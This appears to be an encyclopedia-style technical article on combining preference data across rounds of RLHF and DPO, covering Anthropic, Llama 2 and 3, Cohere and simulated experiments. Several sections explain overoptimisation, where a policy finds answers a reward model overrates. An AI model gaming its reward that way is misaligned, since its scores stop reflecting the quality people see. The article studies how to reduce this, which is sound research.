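# Keeping or discarding earlier preference data in multi-round RLHF and DPO

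## Rounds of preference training and what can be carried over

Developers of language models commonly finish training by showing people pairs of answers, recording which they prefer, and adjusting the model towards the preferred answers. The two main methods of adjustment are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Many teams do this in rounds, each time collecting comparisons of the latest model's answers and training on them. By the fifth round, a team has five batches of comparisons, four of which cover answers from models it has since replaced. It can train on all five batches, only the newest, or some mixture.

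### From comparisons to a trained model

A comparison consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a judge's choice between them. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models. At each turn a worker chose the more helpful and honest of two replies and then continued the conversation, which typically produced about four comparisons. People find it easier to choose between answers than to score them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that labellers struggled to give consistent numerical scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

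In RLHF the team first fits a reward model, a network that reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model links scores to choices. It assumes that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising

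$$\mathcal{L}_R(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Only answers that occur in $D$ enter this loss. The scores of all other answers depend on how the network happens to generalise.

The team then trains the language model against those scores. In this setting the language model goes by the name of policy, because it amounts to a distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over answers to a prompt. The objective is

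$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model, usually the one from which RLHF started. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Most problems with old data arise because the expectation here is over answers from the current policy, while the reward model's loss was over stored pairs.

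Rafailov and colleagues' own method, DPO, does without the separate reward model. For any reward function, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share the prompt, so this term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the loss becomes one that the team can minimise on the policy directly:

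$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The update is large when the policy's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, ranks the pair wrongly, and close to zero when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

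### Why one round is not enough

RLHF and DPO both start from answers that some model wrote, but training changes the model and therefore the answers it writes. Ziegler and colleagues noted in 2019 that a reward model trained on the starting model's samples faces a large distributional shift when it scores a policy that has moved far away. The KL penalty slows this movement but doesn't prevent it. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports, from Anthropic's training curves, an average probability ratio between the trained policy and the starting one of more than $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, which means the starting model would practically never have written most of what the reward model ends up scoring.

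The reward model has to extrapolate on such answers. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that some styles, lengths, formats and loopholes may be rare in the labelled data and common later. For instance, a reward model might have learned that longer answers usually win, which was true of the first model's answers but stops being true once every answer is long. Reinforcement learning makes this worse than ordinary drift because it searches for high scores, and so tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. The score then keeps rising while the quality that people see stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same batch gives little warning of this, because the old policy wrote those pairs too. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) makes the general point that high accuracy on familiar data need not mean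 a well-aligned policy.

Good answers are also harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model was less accurate on pairs in which both answers scored highly. They offer three explanations that act together: the differences are subtler, the training data contain few such answers, and two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores. Fresh comparisons can fix only the shortage of examples.

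Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that even unlimited labels on the first model's answers would generally not give the reward model the best fit to human preferences on the current policy's answers. They assume that a reward model has finite flexibility and cannot represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best fit for the answers in its data. The best fit for first-round answers is usually not the best fit for the current policy's answers. The assumption seems safe in practice, though nobody knows how large the resulting error is in a big reward model.

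The size of the problem also depends on the task. Ziegler and colleagues compared policies whose reward model kept receiving fresh labels during training with policies whose reward model was trained only on the starting model's samples. Labellers preferred the fresh-label policy 71% of the time on summaries from the TL;DR dataset, but were about evenly split on two tasks of continuing a text in a given style (50 to 50 and 52 to 48). This may be because the style tasks needed few labels.

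DPO has no separate reward model to mislead, but old pairs cause a form of the same problem. If the policy has changed since a pair was collected, the pair teaches it to prefer one answer over another when it would now give neither. Rafailov and colleagues address this within a single round by starting the reference model from the model that wrote the pairs. When that model is unavailable, they first fine-tune a reference model on the preferred answers to bring it closer to the one that wrote the pairs.

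The common remedy is to collect new comparisons on the latest model's answers. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) cites the shift as the reason to do this before each new tuning round, since a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on a new model's answers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) argue that repeated collection makes the whole system more complicated and harder to optimise. It also leaves the team with a growing pile of older comparisons.

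### Rules for combining the batches

The batches are $D_1, \dots, D_k$, where $D_i$ contains the comparisons of answers from the policy that entered round $i$. A team in round $k$ can follow several rules for deciding which earlier batches to keep.

Accumulating means training on the union of $D_1$ to $D_k$. Dong and colleagues write this as the update $D \leftarrow D \cup D_t$ at the end of each round. Ziegler and colleagues did this in 2019, retraining their reward model 19 times, each time with one pass through all labels so far. Replacing means training on $D_k$ alone. Fixed-size sampling draws an equal part of every batch, so that the training set never grows. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares these three rules under the names "concatenate", "take last" and "sample".

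Replay keeps the newest batch whole and adds older comparisons up to a share the team chooses. Down-weighting by age keeps every comparison but multiplies the loss on a pair from round $i$ by $\lambda^{k-i}$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Down-weighting is the same as accumulation when $\lambda=1$ and approaches replacement as $\lambda$ approaches 0.

Suppose a team collects 10,000 comparisons in each of five rounds. Suppose also that replay takes a fifth of the mix from older data, in equal parts from rounds one to four, and that down-weighting halves a pair's weight with each round. The table gives the training set for the fifth round.

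| Rule | Comparisons in the fifth training set | Share from round 5 | Share from round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulate | 50,000 | 20% | 20% |
| Replace | 10,000 | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed-size sampling | 10,000 | 20% (2,000) | 20% (2,000) |
| Replay | 12,500 | 80% | 5% |
| Down-weighting by age | 50,000 | 52% of the weight | 3% of the weight |

Accumulation and fixed-size sampling produce datasets that have the same proportions and differ only in size, so comparing them measures the value of more data. Comparing fixed-size sampling with replacement measures the value of matching the current policy, because those datasets are the same size and differ only in proportions. Comparing accumulation with replacement changes both size and proportions at once.

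Accumulation reduces the newest batch's share of the data from 100% in the first round to 50%, 33%, 25% and 20% in the next four, and it would reach 10% in a tenth round. Fixed-size sampling wastes new data, because in round five the team leaves out 8,000 of the 10,000 comparisons it has just paid for. Down-weighting increases noise. With weights that halve each round, the 50,000 comparisons carry about as much statistical information as 28,000 equally weighted ones.

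Age is only a stand-in for what matters, which is how likely the current policy is to write the answers in a pair. A team that still has the older model can compute this directly. Ackermann and colleagues weight each old pair by

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

so that an old comparison between answers the current policy would still give keeps its influence however old it is.

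### Size against match

Older comparisons make the training set larger and cover more kinds of answer. Newer ones are closer to what the policy now writes. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove an inequality that has both considerations in it:

$$\big|J_{\text{learned}}(\pi)-J_{\text{true}}(\pi)\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\pi\,\|\,D_{\text{train}})}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}}$$

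The left side is the gap between the RLHF objective under the learned reward and under the true one. $L_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on answers like those it trained on. The $\chi^2$ divergence is zero when the policy's answers, $D_\pi$, follow the same distribution as the training answers, and grows as the policy produces more answers that were rare in training. More comparisons can reduce $L_{\text{train}}$, and comparisons closer to the current policy reduce the divergence. Tang and colleagues don't derive a rule for dividing a labelling budget between the two.

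In the five-round example, the policy at the start of round five writes the answers in $D_5$. If prompts come from the same source throughout and $D_5$ supplies a share $c$ of the training set, the mismatch factor for this policy is at most $1/\sqrt{c}$. The factor is 1 under replacement. Under accumulation it is at most $\sqrt5$, about 2.2, and reaches that value only if the four older models never write such answers. If we also assume, as an idealisation, that squared error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, five times the data reduces the error factor by $\sqrt5$. Accumulation then matches replacement even when the old data are useless, and does better if they are of any use. Fixed-size sampling can have just as large a mismatch, but it uses only 10,000 comparisons, so it has no extra data to offset the mismatch.

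These are upper bounds, and the idealised calculation leaves out ways that old data can do harm. A reward model may be too small to fit old and new answers at once, as Ackermann and colleagues assume, or the old labels may contradict what judges now want. However, the calculation covers only the start of the round. As training continues, the policy's answers become less like those in $D_5$, and the policy may drift back towards faults that earlier rounds had removed. A reward model trained only on $D_5$ has few examples of those faults and little basis for penalising them.

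### What else a round hands on

Between rounds, a team can keep or drop each of three things separately: the comparisons, the model weights and the reference model.

Deleting $D_1$ from the next training set does not remove what a model has already learned from it. If a team replaces its data but continues from the previous round's weights, its policy has still trained on every batch. Bai and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the old comparisons and retraining their models from scratch in each round. Ziegler and colleagues restarted the reward model at every retraining but continued training the same policy. Even if a team discards both data and weights, the early rounds still influence the later data, because they shaped the models whose answers the judges compared. How much of an earlier preference survives in the weights has to be measured. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) does this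 for successive DPO runs by scoring fixed pairs of answers and checking whether later training has weakened, preserved or strengthened the earlier preference.

The reference model matters because both objectives measure distance from it. If a team resets the reference to the latest policy, that distance returns to zero and the policy can move away again. In DPO, every implicit reward also returns to zero, so a pair the policy learned two rounds ago gets the same initial weight in the gradient as a new one.

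Experiments that change several of these things at once are hard to interpret, as Ackermann and colleagues' test of their weighting scheme shows. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Along with reweighting the old pairs, they moved the KL reference to the latest policy. In a single-seed ablation, standard RLHF beat the dataset's reference summaries 59.6% of the time. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two training stages and 71.7% with three. To keep the weights from varying wildly, they raised them to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become $e^{50}$ times less likely still had about 95% of the weight of an unchanged pair. In further runs, exponents up to 0.03 spread the weights much more and gave win rates between 70% and 74%, with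 no clear trend. Most of the two-stage gain thus seems to come from moving the reference model, and the experiment is weak evidence about how to weight old comparisons.

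## How Anthropic and Meta assembled reward model data round by round

Anthropic, in 2022, and Meta, for Llama 2 and Llama 3, reported adding each round's new preference comparisons to those from earlier rounds when building reward models. Neither company reported testing this against training on the newest batch alone, so their accounts are stronger evidence that accumulating data works than that it is the best approach.

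### Anthropic's weekly loop

Bai and colleagues collected comparisons in three stages, using better models each time. At first they had only a 52-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned to answer as if every conversation followed a set of example dialogues with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Besides the helpfulness conversations described earlier, crowdworkers held red-teaming conversations with it, in which they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of each pair of answers. This "base" batch had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

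For the second batch, the team trained a reward model on the base data. The language model generated several candidate answers, usually 16, and the interface showed workers the one the reward model scored highest. This rejection-sampling batch added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons.

The third batch came from models trained with RLHF. It grew over about five weeks through a loop that the team ran roughly once a week:

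1. Train the best RLHF policy that the current data allow, and deploy it to crowdworkers.
2. Collect comparisons of its answers.
3. Mix these with the existing comparisons and train new reward models on the result.
4. Train new policies against the new reward models, and start again.

Bai and colleagues call this "iterated online RLHF", although they retrain from scratch and "online" usually means continuing to update one model. The loop produced 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no harmlessness comparisons.

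Bai and colleagues used the loop because they had too few comparisons between high-scoring answers. In an earlier experiment, they had split the data from the first two batches in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against one of the two. The two models' scores for the policy agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign of overoptimisation, which Bai and colleagues blamed on the shortage. A policy trained to score highly writes answers in the range where data is missing, so having people compare those answers supplies it.

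As intended, the final reward model scored the rejection-sampling answers higher than the base answers, and the online answers highest. This check is partly circular, because the online policies had been trained to maximise scores from earlier versions of that model.

Reinforcement learning also tends to make a policy's answers more alike, and judges learn little from two nearly identical answers. The team therefore deployed several snapshots at once, from different points in training and different rounds, along with models trained on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Bai and colleagues say only that this "perhaps" improved diversity, but it also let them measure progress, since workers compared old and new models directly. Batches in their loop therefore included answers from earlier policies, not just from the newest one as the definition of $D_k$ suggests. Even a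 team that discarded all earlier batches would have kept some answers from earlier policies.

### Why the newest batch could not stand alone

Anthropic trained the final reward model on all three batches. The online batch made up 22,000 of the about 162,000 comparisons (14%) and 19% of the helpfulness comparisons.

Replacing the earlier data would have been a bad choice here, regardless of its age, because the first two batches contained all the harmlessness comparisons. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. This makes sense, because a detailed answer to a dangerous request looks helpful. A reward model trained only on the online batch would probably have rewarded harmful answers. Discarding old batches is safe only if each new batch covers everything the reward model has to judge, and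 a team that spends each round on its current weak points usually won't have such a batch.

Mixing such different data could overload a small reward model, in line with Ackermann and colleagues' argument about finite flexibility. Bai and colleagues tested a related effect by multiplying the loss on harmlessness comparisons by a constant. Raising the constant from 1 to 10 increased the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% for a 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5% for a 52-billion-parameter model. Larger reward models therefore seem less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture, although the experiment varied the type of comparison, not its age.

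The final reward model agreed with the crowdworkers on 74% of held-out pairs from the base batch, 70% from the rejection-sampling batch and 67% from the online batch. Bai and colleagues read the decline as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart. The amount of training data can't explain all of it, since the rejection-sampling batch had more helpfulness comparisons than the base batch but lower accuracy. It might explain part of the drop on the online batch, which was the smallest. These figures come from one reward model on three test sets, so they reflect how difficult the pairs are but don't show how accurate the model would have been without the older data.

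The loop also didn't stop the reward model from overestimating the policy's improvement. Crowdworkers who compared snapshots of the final policy saw much less improvement than the reward model predicted. Much of the gap arose because the reward model had scored single replies at the end of existing dialogues, while the workers talked to the models from the beginning. Some of the gap remained when the team used the reward model to score the workers' own conversations.

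### The equal-size experiment

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to policies trained on the first two batches. But the online run also had about 20% more comparisons, a reward model that could read twice as much text, and better reinforcement learning settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment.

Anthropic trained one reward model on the base batch of about 44,000 comparisons and another on a dataset of the same total size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three batches. Both datasets contained only helpfulness comparisons. Anthropic then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model with identical settings, and asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots from the two runs. It reported the results as Elo scores, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward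 model was trained on the mixture.

This shows that newer data help even when the dataset doesn't grow. About 30,000 comparisons of better models' answers helped more than the roughly 29,000 base comparisons they replaced. One run used the fixed-size sampling described earlier, and the other represents a team that stopped collecting after its first batch.

The experiment is relevant to whether old data should be kept, but it can't answer that question because no run used only the newest data. The team had only 22,000 online comparisons, so such a run could not have matched the other two in size, but a smaller experiment with 22,000 comparisons in every run would have been possible. Without a run on only the newest data, nobody can tell whether the 15,000 base comparisons that stayed in the mixture helped the policy, hurt it or made no difference. The team also didn't do a run on all 118,000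 helpfulness comparisons with the same settings, which would have shown what accumulation adds to fixed-size sampling.

The mixture also combines two kinds of newer data, so some or even most of the gain could have come from the rejection-sampling batch, which needed no RLHF policy.

Two smaller differences make it harder to say why the newer data helped. Each policy was trained on prompts from its own reward model's dataset, plus model-written prompts, so the runs differed in prompts as well as rewards. The pool of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved. Some of the advantage of the later comparisons may therefore come from better labels or more interesting conversations rather than a closer match to the policy.

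They also measured how much size is worth when the kind of data stays the same. For reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons from the first two batches, accuracy roughly followed

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. If the logarithm is the natural one, doubling the data adds about one percentage point, and going from 44,000 to 118,000 comparisons adds about one and a half. This is a slow return. It's not directly comparable with the error term in Tang and colleagues' inequality, because disagreement among judges limits accuracy however good the reward model is. But it does suggest that a team with tens of thousands of comparisons of one kind shouldn't expect much from more of the same.

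### Llama 2: fourteen batches

Meta worked on a larger scale. For *Llama 2*, its annotators produced 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as Meta added annotators and they became faster. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt and chose between two answers sampled from two variants of the model with varying amounts of randomness. The annotator also rated the strength of the preference on four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure".

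Over this period Meta trained five successive RLHF versions, so a tuning round could draw on several weekly batches. Before each round, Meta collected comparisons using the latest model to keep the reward model accurate on that model's answers.

Meta trained its helpfulness reward model on all the helpfulness comparisons it had collected, and its safety reward model on all the safety comparisons. It gave newer comparisons no extra weight, but later batches were larger, which had a similar effect. The table shows the running total of Meta's own comparisons, with helpfulness and safety combined.

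| Batch | New comparisons | Total so far | Newest batch's share | Share if all batches were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 17,072 | 22,633 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 49,375 | 138,360 | 36% | 20% |
| 8 | 95,235 | 375,729 | 25% | 13% |
| 11 | 136,868 | 776,561 | 18% | 9% |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 18% | 7% |

From the eleventh week on, the newest batch made up 18% or 19% of the accumulated data. The first seven of the 14 batches supplied only 20% of the final total. Accumulation therefore diluted the new data much less than it would have if the batches had been equal in size. If the newest batch matches the current policy's answers, the mismatch factor given earlier is at most $1/\sqrt{0.18}$, or about 2.4, whereas with 14 equal batches it could reach 3.7.

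Keeping the newest batch at 18% of the total is expensive because each batch has to be about 22% larger than the one before. A team with a fixed labelling budget can't do this for long, and would have to either let the newest batch's share shrink or discard some old data. Meta's experience is therefore of limited use to a team that collects the same number of comparisons each round.

Meta also asked annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and gradually move to more complex ones that would teach the model new skills. Discarding the early batches would therefore have removed many of the simple prompts from the reward model's training data, along with the older models' answers.

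Late comparisons were also less decisive. As Llama 2-Chat improved, annotators rated a sharply higher share of pairs "negligibly better / unsure" and expressed a clear preference less often. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the final helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7% of the near-ties, close to the 50% expected by chance. Newer comparisons therefore cover more relevant answers, but their labels are often less certain. This is an argument for keeping older comparisons with a clear winner, although Meta didn't test it.

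Meta used the strength ratings by adding a margin $m$ to the reward model's loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

The margin is larger for stronger preferences and zero for near-ties, so the reward model has to score a clearly better answer further above the worse one. In Meta's tests, the smaller of two sets of margins raised average accuracy on helpfulness from 62.5% to 63.0%. The larger set gave 62.9%, with higher accuracy on clear preferences and lower accuracy on near-ties.

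### The outside data that Meta kept

Meta began with public comparison datasets because it needed a reward model before its own annotators had produced enough data. These datasets contained about 1.5 million comparisons, slightly more than Meta eventually collected itself. Over a million came from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and the rest included Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and data from OpenAI's work on summaries. Meta could have dropped these datasets once it had collected its own data.

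Meta kept the open-source preference datasets because it saw no sign that they harmed the reward model, and because it thought they might help the reward model generalise and make its weaknesses harder for the policy to exploit. There was still a good case for dropping them. Meta points out that the reward model only had to learn preferences about Llama 2-Chat's answers, and no version of Llama 2-Chat had written the answers in these datasets.

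If answers from entirely different sources did no harm, answers from earlier versions of the same model probably did none either. This is only indirect evidence. Meta gives no figures comparing accuracy with and without the public data, and it hoped the data might protect against exploitation but did not measure whether it did.

Meta did experiment with the proportions, and settled on a different mixture for each reward model:

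- **Helpfulness:** all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, combined with "equal parts" of data sampled from Meta's safety comparisons and the public datasets.
- **Safety:** all of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, which made up 90% of the mixture. The other 10% came from Meta's helpfulness comparisons and public helpfulness data.

The description of the helpfulness mixture is ambiguous. The added data may have equalled Meta's helpfulness data in volume, or the two added sources may have equalled each other. In the first case, half of the training set came from outside Meta's helpfulness batches, so the newest batch's share of the training set was about half its share of Meta's helpfulness data.

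For the safety model, the 10% of helpfulness data was especially useful on pairs in which both answers were safe. In such pairs the safer answer is often just the better one, and a model learns little about that from comparisons between a safe answer and a dangerous one. Similarly, Anthropic's older batches covered a type of judgement that its newest batch lacked. A modest amount of data from outside a reward model's main subject can evidently help, but Meta doesn't report results for the mixtures it rejected.

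Meta also plotted the accuracy of its reward models as they trained on more of the weekly data. Accuracy was still rising at the end, and Meta concluded that more annotation would improve it further. But each added week made the dataset both larger and more recent, so the curve doesn't show how much each change contributed. Meta trained the final models for only one pass through the data because training longer had led to overfitting in earlier experiments.

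The data described above trained the reward model. To fine-tune the policy, Meta at first used only answers sampled in the preceding round, but it changed that rule after the policy lost some abilities.

### Llama 3: everything except the near-ties

Meta aligned Llama 3, released in 2024, in six rounds. In each round, it collected new comparisons, trained a reward model, used that model to select sampled answers for fine-tuning, and finished with DPO. Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data available at the time but used only the latest batches for DPO.

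Earlier comparisons could directly influence the Llama 3 reward model's scores only because Meta trained it on the full history. Training started from the pre-trained language model, which had seen no preference data, rather than from the previous round's reward model. Meta had started the Llama 2 reward models from chat model checkpoints so that they would have the chat model's knowledge, and those weights may have carried traces of earlier preferences.

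Annotators again rated their preferences on four levels, but Meta's main change to the data was to keep only the pairs in the top two, "significantly better" and "better". It also dropped the margin from the loss after finding that its benefit shrank as the data grew. Anthropic had filtered less strictly in 2022, leaving out only comparisons with the weakest available preference.

This filter can unintentionally change the balance between old and new data. If near-ties become more common as the model improves, as they did with Llama 2, the filter removes a larger share of each new batch than of the one before. Suppose a team collects 10,000 comparisons in each of five rounds, and the filter removes 20% of the first batch, 30% of the second, and so on up to 60% of the fifth. Of the 30,000 comparisons left, the newest batch supplies 13%, compared with 20% before filtering, and the oldest supplies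 27%. Keeping every round's filtered data would therefore give the oldest answers the most weight. Meta didn't publish figures by round for Llama 3, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown. Meta did make prompts harder as the model improved, to target its weaknesses, and this may have limited the number of near-ties in later rounds.

For each prompt, Meta sampled the two answers from two different models. These could differ in training data and alignment method, so one might be better at code, for example. Like Anthropic's use of several snapshots, this made the answers more varied and near-identical pairs less likely. It also meant that many of the answers in a new batch did not come from the exact model that Meta went on to train.

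Annotators could also improve the answer they had chosen, either by editing it themselves or by giving the model feedback. This produced three ranked answers, with the edited one at the top. Edited answers give the reward model examples that are better than what the deployed models wrote unaided. Editing can provide these high-quality examples immediately, whereas Anthropic had waited for its next policy to produce them.

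Meta also averaged the weights of reward models trained on different versions of the data or with different training settings. The final reward model therefore did not always come from a single data mixture, which makes it even harder to tell how much the rule for combining rounds affected its quality.

### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Meta has continued to accumulate preference data across rounds. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained each reward model for Meta's social chat characters on all the batches collected up to that point. Some other recent reports do not make clear how data from earlier rounds was treated, and in others the question does not arise because no new comparisons were collected.

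Cohere sorted its data by quality instead of age. *Command A* (2025) describes training a reward model in two stages. The first used about 4 million samples that Cohere considered lower in quality and had relabelled with a group of reward models. The second used about 350,000 high-quality samples, with much smaller batches and a peak learning rate less than a tenth as high. Some second-stage labels came from the strength of human preferences and others from groups of models. Where the models' labels conflicted with human judgements, Cohere moved the samples to the first stage.

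This is another way to keep a large amount of doubtful data without letting it dominate. The reward model learns general patterns from the large set and then adjusts to the small one. A team could apply the same idea to rounds by training on the older batches first and the newest last. Cohere doesn't report doing so, although it did work in rounds in at least one part of the project, repeatedly generating answers with its latest checkpoints, scoring them, building preference pairs and retraining. Cohere doesn't explain in its description of the reward model how comparisons from successive rounds entered the two stages.

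Cohere also reports that its reward models memorised their data, and that performance collapsed on a second pass. This matters to teams that accumulate data, because if they keep training the same reward model on the growing dataset, it will have been trained on the first batch five times by the fifth round, even if each round makes only a single pass. Starting a new reward model each round avoids the problem but takes more computation.

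In *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple describes collecting a large volume of preference data on text and images for its reward model, but does not describe separate rounds or give a rule for combining them. Apple reports that human graders disagreed on about 20% to 30% of a random sample of the comparisons, mostly on prompts that were subjective, difficult or obscure. With that much disagreement, small differences in accuracy between two ways of combining batches would be hard to detect without a large test set.

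*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after pre-training, uses no new human labels. It trains the policy against an existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, with a penalty on length. It takes its prompts from HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, but doesn't use the answers or labels during this training. A team that works this way has no batches of its own to combine, but it also has no fresh comparisons to correct the reward model when the policy starts to write answers that the reward model scores inaccurately.

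## Experiments on keeping, sampling or discarding reward model data

Anthropic's equal-size experiment didn't include a run on the newest comparisons alone, and Meta didn't publish one for Llama 2 or Llama 3. Wolf and colleagues included one in simulation. They trained reward models on all batches, on the newest batch, and on a fixed-size sample of every batch, and then trained policies against them. Keeping all batches gave the best policies, but it also gave the reward model four times as much data by the fourth round, which seems to explain most of the advantage.

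### Four simulated rounds

Comparing rules for keeping, sampling or discarding data over several rounds takes more human judgements than most research groups can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labels the comparisons, a smaller "proxy" model learns from the labels, and the policy trains against the proxy. Because the gold model can score any answer at any time, researchers can see when overoptimisation begins.

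The gold model in Wolf and colleagues' experiment had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a project that provides instructions and models for simulating human feedback. The proxies had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. Each round had three steps:

1. The policy from the previous round writes two answers to each of 1,000 AlpacaFarm prompts, and the gold model picks the better one.
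2. A new reward model trains for five passes on the data that the rule selects. It starts from the same checkpoint every time, so it inherits nothing from earlier reward models.
3. The policy returns to the fine-tuned model from which the first round began, and trains for 6,000 reinforcement learning steps against the new reward model.

The prompts stay the same from round to round, so accumulation adds new answers but no new prompts. By the fourth round the three rules give these training sets:

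| Rule | Comparisons | From round 4 | From each earlier round | Updates to the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulate | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 625 |
| Replace | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | about 160 |
| Fixed-size sampling | 1,000 | 250 | 250 | about 160 |

The last column follows from the batch size of 32. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds, but the replacement run had only four because computing time was limited. Four rounds with one seed took about 35 hours on an A100 graphics processor, and scoring the results with the gold model took another 18 hours.

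Wolf and colleagues plotted the gold score against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, measured in nats. The first-round policy's gold score turned negative beyond about 200 nats. After four rounds, the policies still had positive scores at that distance under all three rules. Accumulation scored highest, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Fixed-size sampling scored slightly higher than replacement, and this order had already appeared in the second round.

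The KL penalty was very weak ($\beta = 0.0001$), and the policies moved several times as far as the roughly 25 nats in Anthropic's training curves. This comparison is rough because KL adds up over all the words of an answer. Still, a team that stops training its policy much earlier may see a smaller difference between the rules than the plots show.

Gains shrank after three rounds for most of the methods Wolf and colleagues tried, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with all of them. With accumulated data, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round but did not close.

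Replacement did better on one measurement. Average scores can hide errors on the highest-scoring answers, which matter most because the policy is trained towards them. Wolf and colleagues rescaled the proxy and gold scores and compared their whole distributions, using a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. This discrepancy rose again at high KL in every round when data was accumulated, but stayed low throughout the fourth round when data was replaced. However, the statistic ignores which answer received which score, so a reward model that ranked every answer in reverse order could still match the gold distribution if the scores were symmetric around their average. The policy's gold score is the better guide, and replacement came last on it.

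### Is it the size or the age of the data?

Sampling used the same number of comparisons as replacement and scored only slightly higher, so most of accumulation's lead seems to come from its larger training set. Wolf and colleagues give the same explanation.

The small gain from sampling is weak evidence that old comparisons are better than new ones, since one of the two conditions had only four seeds. The more important result is that sampling did no worse, even though it discarded three quarters of the newest batch. The inequality given earlier allows a mismatch factor of up to 2 for such a dataset, and there was no extra data to make up for it. Sampling also covered fewer prompts, because drawing 250 comparisons at random from each of four batches reaches only about 680 of the 1,000 prompts, while the newest batch has all of them. When Wolf and colleagues drew the sample so that every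 prompt appeared exactly once, the scores improved a little between 100 and 250 nats.

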